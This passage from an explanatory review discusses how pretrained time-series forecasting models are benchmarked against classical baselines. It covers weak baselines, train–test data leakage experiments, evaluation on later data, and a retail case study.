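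Moretti and colleagues want authors to change one design choice at a time and list the rest on a standard "model card". They respond to the objection that competitions such as M4 have driven progress by scoring whole models, arguing that such rankings are too fragile to explain why a model wins. Whole-model scores are what a company needs when choosing a forecaster, but a researcher who credits a new component with a gain needs the more controlled test. Their experiments did not include pretrained models, so the importance of these design choices for such models remains to be tested.

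### A forecaster's view of the baselines

Saqur and colleagues also warn that a good average can hide poor forecasts for particular series. They compare global models to the James-Stein estimator, which improves a group of estimates on average by pulling each one towards a common value. Suppose the common value is 10 and the method moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards it. A series whose true value is 30, and whose data correctly indicate 30, would then get an estimate of 26. This is only an analogy, because a pretrained model also uses the series' history and can adapt to it.

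A specialist working on one business problem may care little about a benchmark average. Drawing on forecasting jobs at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and the payments company Stripe, shakoist argues in *Against Time Series Foundation Models* that even comparisons that include ARIMA do not truly test it, because benchmarks run an automatic procedure instead of a model built by someone who knows the data. shakoist never used AutoARIMA's output directly as a production forecast, and often spent months building checks and restrictions around a model.

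In one project with about 1.7 million series, many of them short, noisy or sparse, shakoist judged that a simple weighted average of past values would be hard to beat for roughly half the series. Each series was given its own exponential smoothing model, with parameters pulled towards values typical of the whole collection. This custom model also learns across series, which is the main advantage of global models.

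The account gives no error figures for these custom models, so it doesn't show how much more accurate they are than the automatic baselines used in benchmarks. It offers a plausible explanation for part of the pretrained models' advantage. These models have learned from many ordinary series, so they may avoid the absurd forecasts that a badly specified ARIMA model can produce. A company that already screens its forecasts would benefit less from this.

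### Leakage

Even with strong baselines, a comparison is unfair if a pretrained model was trained on the test data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data used to train and test 22 pretrained models. Only about 24 of the 401 datasets they found (6%) were absent from every model's training data.

The 94% figure counts a dataset as used if even one of the 22 models trained on it, so it shows how hard it is to find data on which all the models can be compared zero-shot. It does not mean that a typical model has trained on 94% of its test data, and the overlap for a single model can be much smaller. Chronos-2's developers, for example, disclosed no overlap with *fev-bench*.

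Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because datasets appear under different names and in different forms. One collection contains both an Australian electricity dataset and, under another name, a subset of it with every value divided by 1,000. Lag-Llama was trained on the Australian data, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on them as a zero-shot task. Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

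Local models cannot gain from this kind of leakage if everything after the forecast origin is hidden, because their parameters come only from the history of the series they forecast. This also works for boosted trees or a network trained on the collection, as long as all the series stop at the same date. But a pretrained model may have learned from the test period during training, and hiding those observations later does not remove what it learned.

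Leakage can also happen indirectly, through related series. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with public transport in Madrid, in which two models forecast metro ridership without training on it. The model trained on bus, train and road data that stopped before the test period had a mean absolute error of 439. The other trained on those series through the end of the test period and had an error of 248, or 43% lower.

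Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where a smaller share were. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and asked it to forecast the US S&P 500 index in 2020. When the data for the seven indices included the COVID-19 crash, the model's error up to 1 May averaged about 190, compared with 217 when the index data ended in December 2019. For the rest of the period, the two versions performed almost equally.

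These experiments suggest roughly how much leakage would explain the pretrained models' lead. If leakage multiplies the error by $\lambda$ on a share $s$ of tasks, it multiplies the geometric mean error by $\lambda^s$. Chronos-2's MASE on *fev-bench* is about 0.77 times the statistical ensemble's. Leakage as strong as in Madrid would have to affect about 45% of the tasks to explain the whole gap. Leakage as strong as in the stock-market experiment would still leave Chronos-2 about 12% ahead, even if it affected every task.

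The true effect could be larger or smaller. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to exploit related series more than their small transformer did, but say the size of the effect in such models is largely unknown.

Classical baselines can also benefit from hindsight, though more mildly. For example, using the four-method statistical ensemble on M4 data favours a method already known to do well there. The advantage is probably small, because the ensemble has few settings and learns nothing from the test values.

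### What tests on later data can fix

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on whatever they like, then testing every model on observations recorded after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This prevents direct and indirect leakage and removes the hindsight in choosing old competition winners as baselines. Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 this way on US economic series and found no significant difference between it and AutoARIMA.

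Such tests are slow because a twelve-month forecast of monthly data needs a year of new observations. By then, a newer model may have trained on part of that year. Hourly data arrive much faster, so evaluators may be tempted to test mostly on hourly series, which already favour pretrained models.

Later data also tend to cover one short stretch of time, in which many series share the same shocks. And testing on new data doesn't make a comparison fairer if AutoARIMA is set to the wrong seasonal period.

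### Do the replies answer the complaint?

One reply is that the critics are attacking outdated practice, since *GIFT-Eval* and *fev-bench* both include classical methods. Saqur and colleagues faced this objection when they submitted their paper to the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Two of the three reviewers recommended acceptance, but the conference rejected it, and the area chair criticised it for overlooking *GIFT-Eval* and similar benchmarks. The version they published in March 2026 recommends *GIFT-Eval* as an example of open, standardised evaluation.

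The reply answers the charge that these benchmarks lack baselines, but not that their baselines are weak. In *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a carefully tuned linear regression beat networks such as iTransformer and the pretrained model Chronos Base. The paper concludes that the simple baselines in benchmarks such as *GIFT-Eval* are too weak. However, Chronos Base dates from 2024, so beating it does not show that linear regression can match the current leaders.

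Defenders of pretrained models can also argue that they save work. Hyndman agrees that an organisation can apply one model to new data without building and maintaining a separate model for every series, which particularly helps teams without statistical expertise. shakoist accepts pretrained models for users who need a reasonable forecast quickly. But this convenience is not evidence of better accuracy, and the saving is smaller compared with AutoETS or Theta, which need no manual modelling either. Hyndman adds that pretrained models also forecast more slowly, make users dependent on a supplier and produce results that are harder to explain.

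A stronger reply is that some pretrained models can use external drivers, such as planned promotions, which Theta and standard ETS cannot. In PyCon DE's *Foundation Models in Forecasting*, a scientist at the online fashion retailer Zalando describes trying several pretrained models on sales across more than 25 markets. In May 2025 they only matched the existing baseline, and most could not use information about future events. In December the team gave Chronos-2 past and known future drivers, and its percentage error on sales value was 4.6 points lower, without fine-tuning. Its forecasts of related quantities, such as sales value and the number of items sold, were also more consistent.

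This supports the case for pretrained models that can use business information, but it also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The speaker said that Chronos-2 performed about as well as a LightGBM boosted-tree model trained on all the markets together. From the 4.6-point gain alone, a reader would have inferred a clear advantage over existing methods. The team also could not yet use Chronos-2 to forecast individual articles, because it did not scale to that many series.
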